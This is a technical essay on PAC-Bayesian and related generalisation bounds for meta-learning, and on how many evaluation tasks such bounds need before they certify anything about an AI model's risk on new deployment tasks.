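Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, start from a bound that goes back to Maurer (2004). With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the items, every posterior ρ satisfies

$$R(\rho)\;\le\;\hat R(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{2m}} .$$

Because the bound holds for every posterior simultaneously, the developer can look at the results, search for as long as it likes, and then apply the bound to the posterior it chose. It can even choose the posterior that makes the right-hand side smallest.

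When a search selects one prompt from 1,000 equally weighted prompts, the KL divergence is again ln 1,000, or 6.9. With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the margin is 8.4 percentage points. The same formula gives 6.0 points without a search, so searching widens the margin only slightly on a single task with many items.

The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but in a PAC-Bayesian bound the posterior need not be derived from the prior by Bayes' rule. A poor prior makes the KL divergence large and the bound loose, but the bound still holds, whereas a poor prior in a Bayesian hierarchical model could lead to a false limit.

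### Deriving the bound

Let Δ(f) = R(f) − $\hat R$(f) be the amount by which the tested items understate the risk of candidate f. The goal is to bound the average of Δ under ρ. This is hard because the developer chose ρ after seeing the items, and may have favoured the candidates whose risk the items understate.

The derivation begins with a *change of measure*, which replaces an average under ρ with an average under π. For any function φ of the candidates,

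$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}\,\varphi(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\pi}\,e^{\varphi(f)} .$$

*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) attributes this inequality to Donsker and Varadhan. It is easy to check for 1,000 prompts with equal prior weights and a posterior entirely on the winner. The average of $e^{\varphi}$ over all the prompts is at least a thousandth of the winner's own $e^{\varphi}$. Taking logarithms, φ for the winner is at most ln 1,000 plus the logarithm of that average, which is the inequality above. Setting φ = λΔ, for some λ > 0 fixed in advance, gives

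$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}\,\Delta(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln Z,\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\pi}\,e^{\lambda\Delta(f)} .$$

The KL divergence is now the only term on the right-hand side that depends on the developer's choice of ρ. Z depends on which items the evaluator drew, but not on ρ.

By Markov's inequality, Z is at most $\mathbb{E}[Z]/\delta$ with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the only step that can fail through an unlucky draw. Since Z does not depend on ρ, whenever this inequality holds, the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously.

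It remains to calculate the mean of Z, which averages over candidates from the prior and over draws of the items. The prior does not depend on the items, so the two averages can change places. For each fixed candidate, Δ(f) is the average of m independent errors, each within a range of width 1, and Hoeffding's lemma limits the mean of $e^{\lambda\Delta(f)}$ to $e^{\lambda^2/(8m)}$. Putting the steps together,

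$$R(\rho)\;\le\;\hat R(\rho)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8m} .$$

The best λ would be $\sqrt{8m(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))}$, which would reduce the last two terms to $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/(2m)}$. But this λ depends on the results through the KL divergence, and the proof requires λ to be chosen before seeing them. One solution is to prove the bound for many values of λ and divide δ among them. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) has a short proof that avoids λ by applying the change of measure to the squared gap. Both methods add a logarithm of the sample size, such as the $\ln(2\sqrt m)$ in Maurer's version.

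For a finite list of M candidates, there is a simpler argument called the *union bound*. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) applies Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate and adds up the M probabilities of failure. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ), and Alquier attributes the extra ln M to having to learn which of the M predictors is best. The sum is useless for a neural network, whose weights have infinitely many possible settings. PAC-Bayesian bounds therefore use the KL divergence in place of ln M, which is why *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) has the subtitle "A Continuous Union Bound".

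### From items to tasks

A researcher can extend the bound to new tasks by treating each task as one data point. *PAC-Bayes meta-learning with implicit task-specific posteriors* (2020) derives its bound for unseen tasks as a corollary of the single-task theorem, with tasks instead of items drawn independently from the environment. The number of tasks n replaces the number of items m in the denominator. A full theory of meta-learning also has to account for the limited number of items the learner has within each task.

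PAC-Bayesian meta-learning bounds use the task environment setting that Baxter introduced in 2000. Baxter's own guarantee depends on a *capacity*, roughly the number of substantially different hypothesis spaces the learner could choose. The guarantee covers the worst case over all environments, so it does not improve when the data are easy. It also shows that tasks can share information, because each task needs fewer examples as the number of tasks n grows, provided the capacity grows slowly enough with n.

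Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, brought PAC-Bayes into this setting. A good prior makes a new task easier to learn, but the single-task bound holds only if the learner chooses the prior without using that task's training data. They therefore learn the prior from earlier tasks. The learner starts with a *hyper-prior*, a distribution over priors fixed in advance, and uses the earlier tasks to update it to a *hyper-posterior*. For a new task, the learner draws a prior from the hyper-posterior and trains with it. Every term in their bound can be computed from data, so a learner can minimise the bound directly.

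Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, applied a separate single-task bound to each tested task and combined them with a union bound, which put the KL divergence under a square root. Ignoring logarithmic terms, a divergence of 6.9 adds $6.9/\sqrt n$ to Pentina and Lampert's bound and about $1.9/\sqrt n$ to the environment part of Amit and Meir's. They also turned the bound into a practical training method for deep neural networks.

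Many variants followed, and *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (2022) derives several forms from one argument. Zakerinia and colleagues observe that nearly all of these bounds represent what a learner carries from old tasks to new ones as a prior over models. This suits a learned starting point for training, but not a learned optimiser or a separate network that generates the weights of each new model.

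### The 2024 theorem

Zakerinia and colleagues therefore put the distributions on learning algorithms. An algorithm here is anything that takes a set of items from one task and returns a distribution over models. It could be a fine-tuning recipe with a particular starting point, learning rate and number of steps. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the tasks and their items,

$$R(\rho)\le\hat R(\rho)+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{4\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}}_{\text{environment term}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\rho}[C(A)]+\ln\frac{8mn}{\delta}+1}{2mn}}}_{\text{within-task term}}$$

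for every choice of ρ and of the hyper-posteriors $H_A$, where

$$C(A)=\mathrm{KL}(H_A\,\|\,H_A^0)+\mathbb{E}_{P\sim H_A}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(A(S_i)\,\|\,P\big).$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, m | Number of tasks, and of items per task |
| $S_i$ | The m items from task i |
| A | A learning algorithm |
| $A(S_i)$ | The distribution over models that A returns after training on $S_i$ |
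| π | *Meta-prior*: weights on the algorithms, fixed before the data |
| ρ | *Meta-posterior*: weights on the algorithms, chosen after the data |
| R(ρ) | Expected risk on a new task, after an algorithm drawn from ρ has trained on m items from that task |
| $\hat R(\rho)$ | Average loss on the tested tasks' items, the same items on which the algorithms trained |
| P | A prior over models |
| $H_A^0$, $H_A$ | Hyper-prior and hyper-posterior for algorithm A: distributions over P, fixed before the data and chosen after it |
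| δ | Largest allowed probability that the bound is false |

The environment term accounts for the random sampling of tasks and contains n but not m. The within-task term accounts for the random sampling of items in each task, and it is needed because $\hat R$ is a training error. An algorithm that memorised its items would have an $\hat R$ of zero on every task, but its models would depend heavily on those items and lie far from any common prior, so the sum of divergences in C(A) would be large.

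The hyper-posterior reduces that sum when the tasks have something in common. Suppose fine-tuning on each of five tasks moves the model's weights in roughly the same direction. A prior centred on the average of the five results is then much closer to each of them than a prior centred on the original weights. Moving the prior to that average adds one divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(H_A\|H_A^0)$, and reduces five others. Zakerinia and colleagues describe the hyper-posterior as a mathematical device for measuring this similarity. Learning a new task requires only ρ.

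For five tasks of 1,000 items, with 95% confidence and every KL divergence set to zero, the environment term is 0.72 and the within-task term is 0.04. With 100,000 items per task, the within-task term drops to 0.004 and the environment term stays at 0.72. Adding tasks reduces the environment term, but it helps the within-task term less than one would expect from the denominator 2mn. The divergences that all tasks share, KL(ρ‖π) and $\mathrm{KL}(H_A\|H_A^0)$, are spread over all nm items, but the sum in C(A) has one divergence per task, so it grows with n. Dividing that sum by nm leaves the average divergence per task divided by m, which only more items per task can reduce. Pentina and Lampert note the same limits in their own bound, where unlimited tasks with a few items each leave uncertainty within the tasks, and unlimited items from a few tasks leave uncertainty about the environment.

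### How the proof separates the two terms

The proof uses a quantity that nobody can observe, the true average risk on the n tested tasks of the models that learned those tasks. Writing it as $\tilde R(\rho)$ splits the gap in two:

$$R(\rho)-\hat R(\rho)=\big[R(\rho)-\tilde R(\rho)\big]+\big[\tilde R(\rho)-\hat R(\rho)\big].$$

The left bracket compares new tasks with tested ones. The proof treats each task and its training items as a single data point. An algorithm's loss on that data point is the true risk of the model it learned there, which lies between 0 and 1. The n data points are independent draws from the environment, so the single-task bound applies with n in place of m. Replacing δ with δ/2 in that bound makes the logarithm $\ln(4\sqrt n/\delta)$ and gives the environment term.

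The right bracket compares true and measured results on the tested tasks. For this part, Zakerinia and colleagues repeat the derivation with a larger kind of candidate, a bundle that contains an algorithm A, a prior P, and one model for each task. They define two ways of drawing such a bundle:

- Using the data, draw A from ρ, then P from $H_A$, then each task's model from $A(S_i)$.
- Without the data, draw A from π, then P from $H_A^0$, then every model from P.

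Changing measure from one distribution to the other adds a term equal to the KL divergence between them. Both draws follow the same stages, so this divergence is a sum with one part for each stage: KL(ρ‖π) for the algorithm, $\mathrm{KL}(H_A\|H_A^0)$ for the prior, and the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(A(S_i)\|P)$ for the models. These are the divergences in the numerator of the within-task term.

In the draw without data, no model depends on the items that will score it. The tasks are also independent, so the exponential average becomes a product of n factors. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by $e^{\lambda^2/(8n^2m)}$, so the product is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8nm)}$, which gives the denominator 2mn. Markov's inequality then applies as before. The proof repeats this for every whole number λ from 1 to 4mn and divides the other half of δ among them, which gives ln(8mn/δ). The extra 1 comes from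 rounding the best λ to a whole number.

Zakerinia and colleagues also prove a tighter version for when all algorithms share the same hyper-prior. The divergence KL(ρ‖π) then no longer appears in the within-task term but remains in the environment term.

### What selecting on the evaluation suites costs

If nobody used the suites to choose or train the model, this theorem is unnecessary. The KL divergences are then zero, but with five tasks of 1,000 items the theorem's two remaining terms still give a margin of 0.76, compared with 0.55 from Hoeffding's inequality alone. Hoeffding's inequality needs no within-task term, even though the suites measure each risk imperfectly. It requires only that a fixed model's scores on randomly drawn suites are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have the average risk over the environment as their expected value, which is true even if each suite has one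 item.

PAC-Bayes becomes useful when the developer has used the suites to make choices. If it picked one prompt from a list of M, and wrote the list before seeing results, the union bound over tasks gives

$$\mu\;\le\;\bar R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\bar R$ is the chosen prompt's average score on the suites and μ is its average risk over the environment.

| Prompts compared (M) | Penalty (ln M) | Margin with five tasks | Tasks needed for a margin of 0.55 |
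|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.73 | 9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.87 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.995 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1.30 | 28 |

The penalty grows slowly with the number of prompts compared, so a developer with hundreds of tasks could compare a million prompts and loosen the bound only modestly. With five tasks, choosing among 1,000 prompts makes the bound vacuous unless the winner's average risk is below 0.5%. A bound based on counting passes is a little tighter. If the winner passes all five tasks, the upper limit on the share of tasks it fails is 86%, compared with 45% for a prompt chosen in advance.

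The figure of 6.9 for 1,000 prompts assumes equal prior weights and a single selected prompt. A developer who expected the standard prompt to do well could give it half the prior weight and split the rest equally. The penalty would then be only ln 2, about 0.7, if the standard prompt were selected, and 7.6 if any other were, slightly more than with equal weights. If the best 100 prompts are about equally good, the system could instead use one of them at random for each request. With equal prior weights, the KL divergence is then ln 10, about 2.3. The KL divergence depends on how far the results narrowed the choice of prompts, whereas the union bound's penalty depends on the length of the whole list.

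A simpler alternative is to select on some tasks and test on the others. A developer who picks a prompt on two suites and evaluates it on the remaining three can use the plain Hoeffding margin for three tasks, however many prompts they tried. That margin is 0.71, compared with 0.995 when all five suites are used for both selection and testing. However, two tasks are a poor basis for choosing, so the selected prompt may be worse. For a developer who needs a guarantee from very few tasks, holding some back is still better when the list of prompts is long.

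The formula with ln M also assumes that the list existed beforehand, but in practice people look at failures, edit the prompt and try again. If a developer picks the best-scoring of ten possible edits in each of ten rounds, the search could end at any of $10^{10}$ prompts, so the penalty is $\ln 10^{10} \approx 23$, even though the developer tried only 100. When someone writes the edits after reading the model's mistakes, nobody can list the possible final prompts, but a prior over all texts would still cover them. A language model chosen in advance could supply this prior. If it assigned the final prompt probability $e^{-150}$, the penalty would be 150.

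Choosing one of 20 checkpoints gives a KL divergence of only ln 20, or 3.0, but training the weights on the suites can make the divergence infinite, because a single exact setting of continuous weights has a prior probability of zero. The usual remedy is to add random noise to the weights and give the guarantee for the noisy model. If prior and posterior are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ in every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². More noise makes the divergence smaller but may also make the model worse. If fine-tuning moves each of a billion weights by 1% of σ, the divergence is 50,000 and the environment term for five tasks is about 71, which makes the bound vacuous because any value above 1 does.

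The bound depends heavily on whether the developer fine-tunes one model on all five suites or a separate copy on each. A much smaller divergence of 100 belongs in the environment term if it comes from training one model on all five suites, and it raises that term to 3.2. If the developer instead applies one fixed recipe separately to each suite, and each copy lies at a divergence of 100 from a common prior, the divergences belong in the within-task term. With 1,000 items per task, that term is then about 0.23, and the environment term is still 0.72. However, the bound for separate copies applies to hospitals that fine-tune the model on 1,000 letters of their own with the same recipe, not to hospitals that use the developer's model as it comes.

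Even for fine-tuning recipes, an evaluator can avoid the within-task term by training each copy of the model on some of its task's items and scoring it on the others. The held-out scores are then unbiased measurements of the recipe's performance. If the recipe was also fixed in advance, the plain Hoeffding bound over tasks applies to it too.

### Uniform stability inside the tasks

*Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (Farid and Majumdar, 2021) keeps PAC-Bayes for the step from tested tasks to new ones but uses uniform stability within each task. An algorithm has *uniform stability* β if replacing any one of its m training items changes its expected loss on any item by at most β, where the expectation is over random starting points for training. Gradient descent with few steps tends to be stable because each item affects only a few weight updates.

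Stability limits overfitting. A training item and a fresh item from the same task come from the same distribution, so the expected loss on the training item equals the expected loss the fresh item would have if the two were swapped before training. By stability, the swap changes the loss on the fresh item by at most β. The expected training loss can therefore understate the expected loss on fresh items by at most β.

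Farid and Majumdar first treat each task's training loss as one data point and apply the PAC-Bayesian bound to n such points. This limits the expected training loss on future tasks. Adding β then gives a limit on the expected risk:

$$R(\rho)\;\le\;\hat R(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}+\beta .$$

Here π and ρ are distributions over starting points for training. If the evaluator also scores each task on v items that the algorithm did not train on, the last term falls to mβ/(m + v), because overfitting can affect only the scores on the m training items, which are a share m/(m + v) of all scored items.

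This approach avoids a separate PAC-Bayesian bound, with its own divergence, for every task. The bound still depends on n in the same way, and Farid and Majumdar state it only for eight or more tasks, so it would not apply to five suites. The definition of β is also strict, because it covers every possible training set and every item. For a language model that learns from examples in its prompt and answers deterministically, β would be 1 if replacing one example turned a right answer into a wrong one in even a single case.

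### Information-theoretic bounds

A related family of results uses *mutual information*, which measures how much the learner's output reveals about the data behind it. If a developer picks one of 1,000 prompts, the choice can carry at most ln 1,000 of information, the same 6.9 as before. The guarantee is weaker, though, because information-theoretic bounds limit the average gap, whereas PAC-Bayesian bounds hold with high probability, as *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) explains. An average gap of 5 percentage points over many possible evaluations is compatible with a gap of 50 points in one out of ten, and the hospital would not know whether it was relying on one of those.

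Information-theoretic bounds are also harder to compute. Mutual information equals the average KL divergence from the posterior to the best possible prior, which is the average of all the posteriors that repeated evaluations would produce. An evaluator would need to know the environment to find that prior. The bounds in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* (2020) therefore depend explicitly on the distributions of tasks and of data within each task. They can help explain why a method generalises in a given environment, but an evaluator with only five sets of scores cannot calculate them. More recent work on these bounds includes *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025).

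### A prior fixed before the data

All the PAC-Bayesian bounds above assume that the tested tasks and the future tasks are independent draws from the same environment. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-learning with Data-Dependent Prior* (2021) relaxes other assumptions but keeps this one. The KL divergence compares the developer's choices before and after the evaluation, so it can't show whether the assumption holds. A model tested only on coding could have a divergence of zero and still fail at writing discharge letters.

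The bounds above also require a loss with a known maximum, because Hoeffding's lemma depends on the width of the loss's range. Failure rates meet this requirement because they can't exceed 1. The harm from a wrong dose in a discharge letter has no obvious maximum, so a bound on the failure rate doesn't limit expected harm. Zakerinia and colleagues cite work by Rothfuss and others that extends the bounds to unbounded losses.

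The remaining assumption is that the developer fixed the prior before seeing the data. The derivation uses this assumption to swap the order of the averages over candidates and over items. If the prior could depend on the results, a developer could put all of the prior's weight on the winning prompt and report a divergence of zero. In the example with 1,000 lucky and unlucky prompts, this would bring back the false limit of 55%.

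A set of prompts can easily satisfy this condition, for instance if the developer deposits the list and the weights with a third party before the evaluation. The condition is much harder to meet for pretrained models. The natural prior for a fine-tuned language model is a distribution centred on its pretrained weights, since fine-tuning tends to end near them. If the enormous dataset used for pretraining included items from the suites, or discussions of their answers, this prior depends on the evaluation data. To rule this out, the developer would have to search the whole training set for copies, paraphrases and translations of every item. An outsider without access to the training set could not check the result.

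Even if the training data contain none of the evaluation tasks, developers' choices can make the weights depend on those tasks. For example, a developer might keep one mixture of training data over another because earlier models trained on it scored better on a coding suite. Each such choice adds a penalty to the bound, and after several generations of models nobody can say how many alternatives there were. The plain Hoeffding bound has the same problem. It requires a model that was fixed before the evaluation, and freezing the weights now does not meet that requirement if years of comparisons on the same public suites shaped the model.

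Writing new items for the old suites solves only part of this problem. Fresh Python bugs, collected after the developer froze the weights, give a fair measurement of the model's risk on Python bugs. But the developer knew that fixing Python bugs would be one of the tasks and may have trained the model for it. The environment term requires the tasks themselves to be independent of the model. Farid and Majumdar avoid this problem in their experiments by training the prior on separate held-out data. The equivalent for a pretrained model is to freeze the weights before someone else draws the tasks from the environment.

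## How many tasks do these bounds need before they say anything?

Suppose a developer meets every condition of the theorem by Zakerinia and colleagues, including a prior that it fixed before anyone drew the tasks. How strong is its guarantee? That depends mostly on the environment term, which grows with the divergence KL(ρ‖π) and shrinks with the number of tasks n. At 95% confidence the term has these values:

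| Divergence | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 100 | Tasks needed for a term of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 367 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 889 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.73 | about 5,400 |

Even with a divergence of zero, the developer needs 367 tasks to bring the term down to 10 percentage points. A divergence of 100 is small for a model that trained on the suites, because under the formula for noisy weights, moving just 200 weights by one standard deviation of the noise is enough to reach 100. At that divergence, the term stays above 1 until the developer has 54 tasks. The bound also adds the measured loss and the within-task term to this term.

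### Ten tasks and two weights

Zakerinia and colleagues calculated their bound for a simulated environment, where it fell below 1 at ten tasks. Five earlier bounds, including Pentina and Lampert's and Amit and Meir's, were still vacuous with fewer than 20 tasks. Each task is to separate the points of a square with a straight line through its centre. Two weights, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, fix the line's direction. The learner sees five labelled points per task.

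Few real environments would be this favourable. Most of the lines lie within about 12 degrees of the average line, so a classifier with both weights fixed at 10 would label an average of about 93% of points correctly across tasks without learning anything. Having only two weights also keeps the divergence small. The learner starts from a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20. Moving its centre to the true average adds only 0.25 to the divergence, and narrowing it to a tenth of its width adds about 3.6. The tasks are also certain to be independent draws from one environment, because a computer drew them.

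Even so, the bound is nearly useless at ten tasks. With five points per task and 95% confidence, the two penalty terms add up to 0.84 before adding any divergence or training error. The best possible guarantee is therefore an average error of at most 84% on new tasks, whereas random guessing would give 50%.

### Measured error and certified error

The same paper has an experiment on real images, with ten training tasks of 600 images each from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. In one version, each task assigns labels to the digits differently, so the correct label for a picture of a 3 might be "7". In the other, each task rearranges 200 of the pixels differently. The learner then has to learn 20 new tasks from 100 images each.

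On new tasks with permuted labels, Zakerinia and colleagues measured an average error of 7.9% for their method, 13.7% for Amit and Meir's, and 19.6% for learning each task separately. With shuffled pixels, both meta-learning methods had an error of 9.9%, compared with 28.9% for separate learning. Most of the gain over Amit and Meir's method came from letting the starting point for training differ from the prior in the penalty. When the two had to be identical, the error with permuted labels rose to 15.5%.

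These are all uncertified test errors. The paper reports no value of the bound for these networks, but its formulas allow a rough calculation. The chosen noise levels alone add about 44 per weight to the divergence, and training cannot reduce this. For a network with only 1,000 weights, the divergence would be at least 44,000, and the environment term for ten tasks would be about 47.

Minimising such a bound can prevent overfitting even if the bound is meaningless as a guarantee, because its penalty discourages the learner from moving far from what worked on earlier tasks. But the penalty can also do harm. With this little data, the bounds derived by Rezazadeh (2022) and Guan and Lu (2022) had penalties so large that training mostly reduced the penalty instead of fitting the images. Their error with permuted labels was about 90%, no better than guessing among ten digits.

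The experiment's code also corrects a bug in the calculation of KL divergences that later studies had inherited from Amit and Meir's implementation. A bug like this would invalidate a certificate, but not a test error measured on new tasks.

The 20 new tasks give a much better guarantee than the theorem. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average error of 7.9% on 20 independently drawn tasks gives a 95% upper limit of about 35% on the average error over the environment, however many weights the network has.

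### A certificate from 10,000 tasks

Farid and Majumdar computed certified values for their bound, and noted that earlier work on meta-learning bounds had reported none. In each of their simulated tasks, a model decides whether points in a disc lie inside a smaller circle, whose centre and radius vary from task to task. With 99% confidence, they certified an average loss of at most 0.221 on new tasks. They measured a loss of 0.166 on 1,000 new tasks, so the bound is fairly tight. On the same problem, Amit and Meir's bound was about 1.05.

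This certificate used 10,000 training tasks, plus 500 more to choose the prior. With ten training tasks, the environment term in Farid and Majumdar's bound would be at least 0.57, even if the divergence were zero. Computing the certified value took about three days, although training took less than an hour.

The second example uses real text. The learner has to assign each sentence to one of four Wikipedia articles after seeing one sentence from each article. The certified loss was 0.50 and the measured loss was 0.39. These are rescaled losses rather than error rates, and the accuracy was about 60%. The training tasks came from 625 articles, enough for only 156 tasks with no article in common. Creating more tasks than that means reusing articles, which makes it harder to treat the tasks as independent draws.

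On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the bound was vacuous. Farid and Majumdar attribute this partly to the larger divergence of deep convolutional networks. They still trained with a reweighted version of the penalty and reached 88% accuracy with one example per character, but without a guarantee.

### Faster rates when the model rarely fails

Like the Hoeffding margin, the environment term shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If the observed risk is close to zero, a tighter bound is available. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, describe the standard version, which goes back to Maurer. It uses the KL divergence between two coins that fail with probabilities q and p,

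$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Applied to tasks, the bound is

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\,|\,R)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n},$$

where $\hat R$ is the average risk on the tested tasks and R the average over the environment. An evaluator finds the largest R that satisfies the inequality and uses it as the upper limit. For middling risks, kl(q|p) is close to 2(p − q)², which leads back to the familiar square root. For $\hat R = 0$ it equals −ln(1 − R), so the limit is 1 minus the exponential of minus the right-hand side. With many tasks this is close to the right-hand side itself, which shrinks almost as fast as 1/n.

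(The paper prints 2n rather than n in the denominator. That must be a slip, because a clean record on ten tasks would then give a limit of 21%, below the 26% that no valid method can beat.)

The table compares both versions for a clean record with zero divergence. Each uses δ/2, as the environment term does. The last column shows the limit from counting passes alone.

| Tasks | Square-root term | Fast-rate limit | Counting passes |
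|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.065 | 0.03 |
| Needed for 0.1 | 367 | 62 | 29 |

The improvement is large with 100 tasks, but with five or ten it is too small to change anyone's decision. For the developer's five suites, which have an average risk of 4%, the limit drops from 76% to 71%. If the developer fixed the model in advance, it does not need a PAC-Bayesian bound and can refine Hoeffding's inequality in the same way, which lowers the earlier limit of 59% to 54%.

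Fast rates don't remove the divergence term either. With a divergence of 100 and ten clean tasks, the limit is 99.997%, barely below the vacuous value of 100%. Lowering it to 0.1 takes 1,024 tasks, which is far fewer than 5,400 but still far too many for a developer who has ten.

Guan and Lu's fast-rate bound for meta-learning was one of the five that remained vacuous below 20 tasks in the simulated environment. Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023) showed in *Bayes meets Bernstein at the meta level* that the extra risk from learning a prior from n tasks can fall as 1/n, even when learning within each task is slower. That result compares the learned prior with the best available one, so a developer could have a prior close to the best and still have a high risk on new tasks.

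Zakerinia and Lampert's own contribution is a bound for suites of unequal size. Suppose four suites have 1,000 items each and the fifth has 50. They show that the usual proof of fast rates would let the suite of 50 determine how fast the bound shrinks, and they prove a different bound in which small suites don't slow down the large ones. They also point out that the evaluator has to choose which average to bound. Weighting every task equally suits a company that wants every client satisfied, while weighting tasks by their number of items suits one that wants to make as few mistakes as possible overall. The new bound is useful for mixed collections of benchmarks, but it improves the estimates within tasks, and the developer still has only five tasks.

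### What a shared representation buys

Assumptions about how tasks resemble each other can reduce the number of tasks a bound needs by more than a sharper inequality can. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) assumes that all tasks share an unknown representation of the inputs and differ only in a simple final step.

For example, suppose each input has 1,000 features, but only five combinations of them matter, the same five for every task. Each task weights the five combinations differently. With enough items, a learner can find one task's weighted sum, which is a single direction in the space of 1,000 features. Five tasks give five directions. If none of these is a weighted sum of the other four, together they determine the five-dimensional space that contains the solution to every task, including new ones. The learner then has to estimate five numbers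 for a new task instead of 1,000.

Under this assumption, more items per task do help with new tasks, and five tasks can be enough. But the tasks must have what Tripuraneni and colleagues call *task diversity*. If all five tasks used only the same two combinations, the learner could not discover the other three, no matter how many items each task had.

This guarantee helps a developer with about ten tasks only if the tasks share fewer than ten dimensions, the tested tasks cover all of them, and the new task has no dimension of its own. The developer cannot confirm the last condition from ten scores. The guarantee also covers only learners that train on labelled items from the new task.

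An evaluator of a fixed model could use the same idea. If the risk on every task were a weighted sum of the model's failure rates on four skills, with known weights, four suitably different tasks would determine the risk on all others. But the weights would be hard to justify for a task nobody has tested.

Without such knowledge, even a large number of related tasks may not help. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) proves this even when all the tasks have the same best classifier, which seems ideal for pooling data. If the number of items per task stays fixed, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement from adding tasks, unless it knows enough about them. Some tasks may contain almost no information about the target, and a learner with a few items from each cannot reliably tell which. Knowing how the tasks rank by closeness to the target is enough to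 restore nearly optimal results.

Hanneke and Kpotufe don't assume that the tasks are random draws from one environment, so their theorem is consistent with the environment term. It shows that a developer who distrusts this assumption can't make up for it by collecting many loosely related benchmarks and using an algorithm to identify the relevant ones.

### In-context learning and scaling laws

Language models can pick up a task from examples in their prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse this as meta-learning, with each pretraining prompt as a separate task. For a simplified Transformer with k learned features, they bound the average gap between the trained model and the best possible predictor. Apart from constants and logarithms, the part of the bound due to limited pretraining data is

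$$\frac{k}{nm}+\frac1n$$

for n independent prompts with m examples each. Longer prompts shrink the first part but not the second. With ten prompts, 1/n is 0.1, but the unspecified constant could make the bound much larger, so the formula certifies nothing at that size. The experiments varied n from 500 to 2,000 in one comparison.

Wakayama and Suzuki also show that the error from not knowing which type of task a prompt contains falls exponentially as the prompt gets longer. This could help a hospital that pastes example letters into its prompts, if the pretraining mixture included letters of this type. The theory concerns the number of pretraining tasks, which is very large for a commercial model, and doesn't reduce the number an evaluator has to test.

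In practice, more pretraining data makes later learning more accurate, but earlier analyses of shared representations gave error rates for the new task that did not depend on the amount of pretraining data. In *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) choose the representation that keeps the final step as simple as possible on the hardest observed task. They prove that the error on a new task then falls faster with each additional example from that task if pretraining used more examples per task.

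In Fukuchi and colleagues' theorem, the required number of tasks grows only as a power of ln m. For 1,000 items per task and a power of 2, that would be 48 tasks, times an unknown constant. Adding items to each task helps very slowly. In the best case the theorem covers, halving the shortfall in the learning rate's exponent means going from 1,000 items per task to a million. The theorem also requires a nearly uniform distribution of tasks, so that the observed ones approximately cover the whole family. Ten tasks could do this only in a very narrow family. Fukuchi and colleagues acknowledge that finding a concrete class of representations that satisfies another of their conditions is still an open problem.

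Independence within tasks is easier to relax than independence between them. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Huang and Michailidis, 2026) adapts PAC-Bayes to systems whose state at each moment depends on the one before, so that the observations within a task are not independent. The same is true of the steps an AI agent takes within an episode. Huang and Michailidis still assume that the tasks themselves are independent draws from a shared environment, so ten recordings count as ten tasks, however long they are.

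Simulation is the one setting where it is easy to get enough tasks. In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) train neural networks to do statistical estimation on artificial datasets, each of which counts as a task. Under favourable conditions, the number of training tasks has to grow only slightly faster than the number of observations in each dataset. Ten tasks would be far too few for datasets of any useful size, but a statistician who has specified the distribution of tasks can easily generate thousands more.

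## When are evaluation tasks and deployment tasks exchangeable?

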